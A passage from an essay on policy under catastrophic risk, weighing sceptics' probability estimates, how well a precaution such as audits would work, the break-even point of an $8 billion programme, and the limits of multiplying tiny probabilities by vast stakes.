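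Some sceptics in the adversarial collaboration reasoned this way. One called a 1 per cent risk high. Another said that a 1 per cent chance of 60 per cent of humanity dying and a 25 per cent chance were both "too damn high" and warranted the same policy. That is right for precautions that impose little burden, but some measures are justified at a 25 per cent risk and not at 1 per cent.

The calculation assumes that the precaution works. A sceptic may accept the 5 per cent estimate and still object that audits would find nothing. If the measure removes only a ten-thousandth of the risk instead of a hundredth, the $8 billion programme breaks even when the probability of catastrophe is 1 per cent, and the person who puts it at 0.1 per cent should reject the programme. Policy disagreements often depend as much on how well a measure would work as on how likely the catastrophe is.

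Multiplying probability by stakes also becomes less convincing as the probability shrinks and the stakes grow. If the loss includes all the people who might live in the next million years, even a one in a million risk could justify almost any expense, as could many other far-fetched dangers. Sceptics can reasonably refuse to let such calculations settle policy, but that objection does not apply to a probability as high as 0.1 per cent. In a typical year two or three American homes in every thousand have a fire, and most owners think insurance worth buying.
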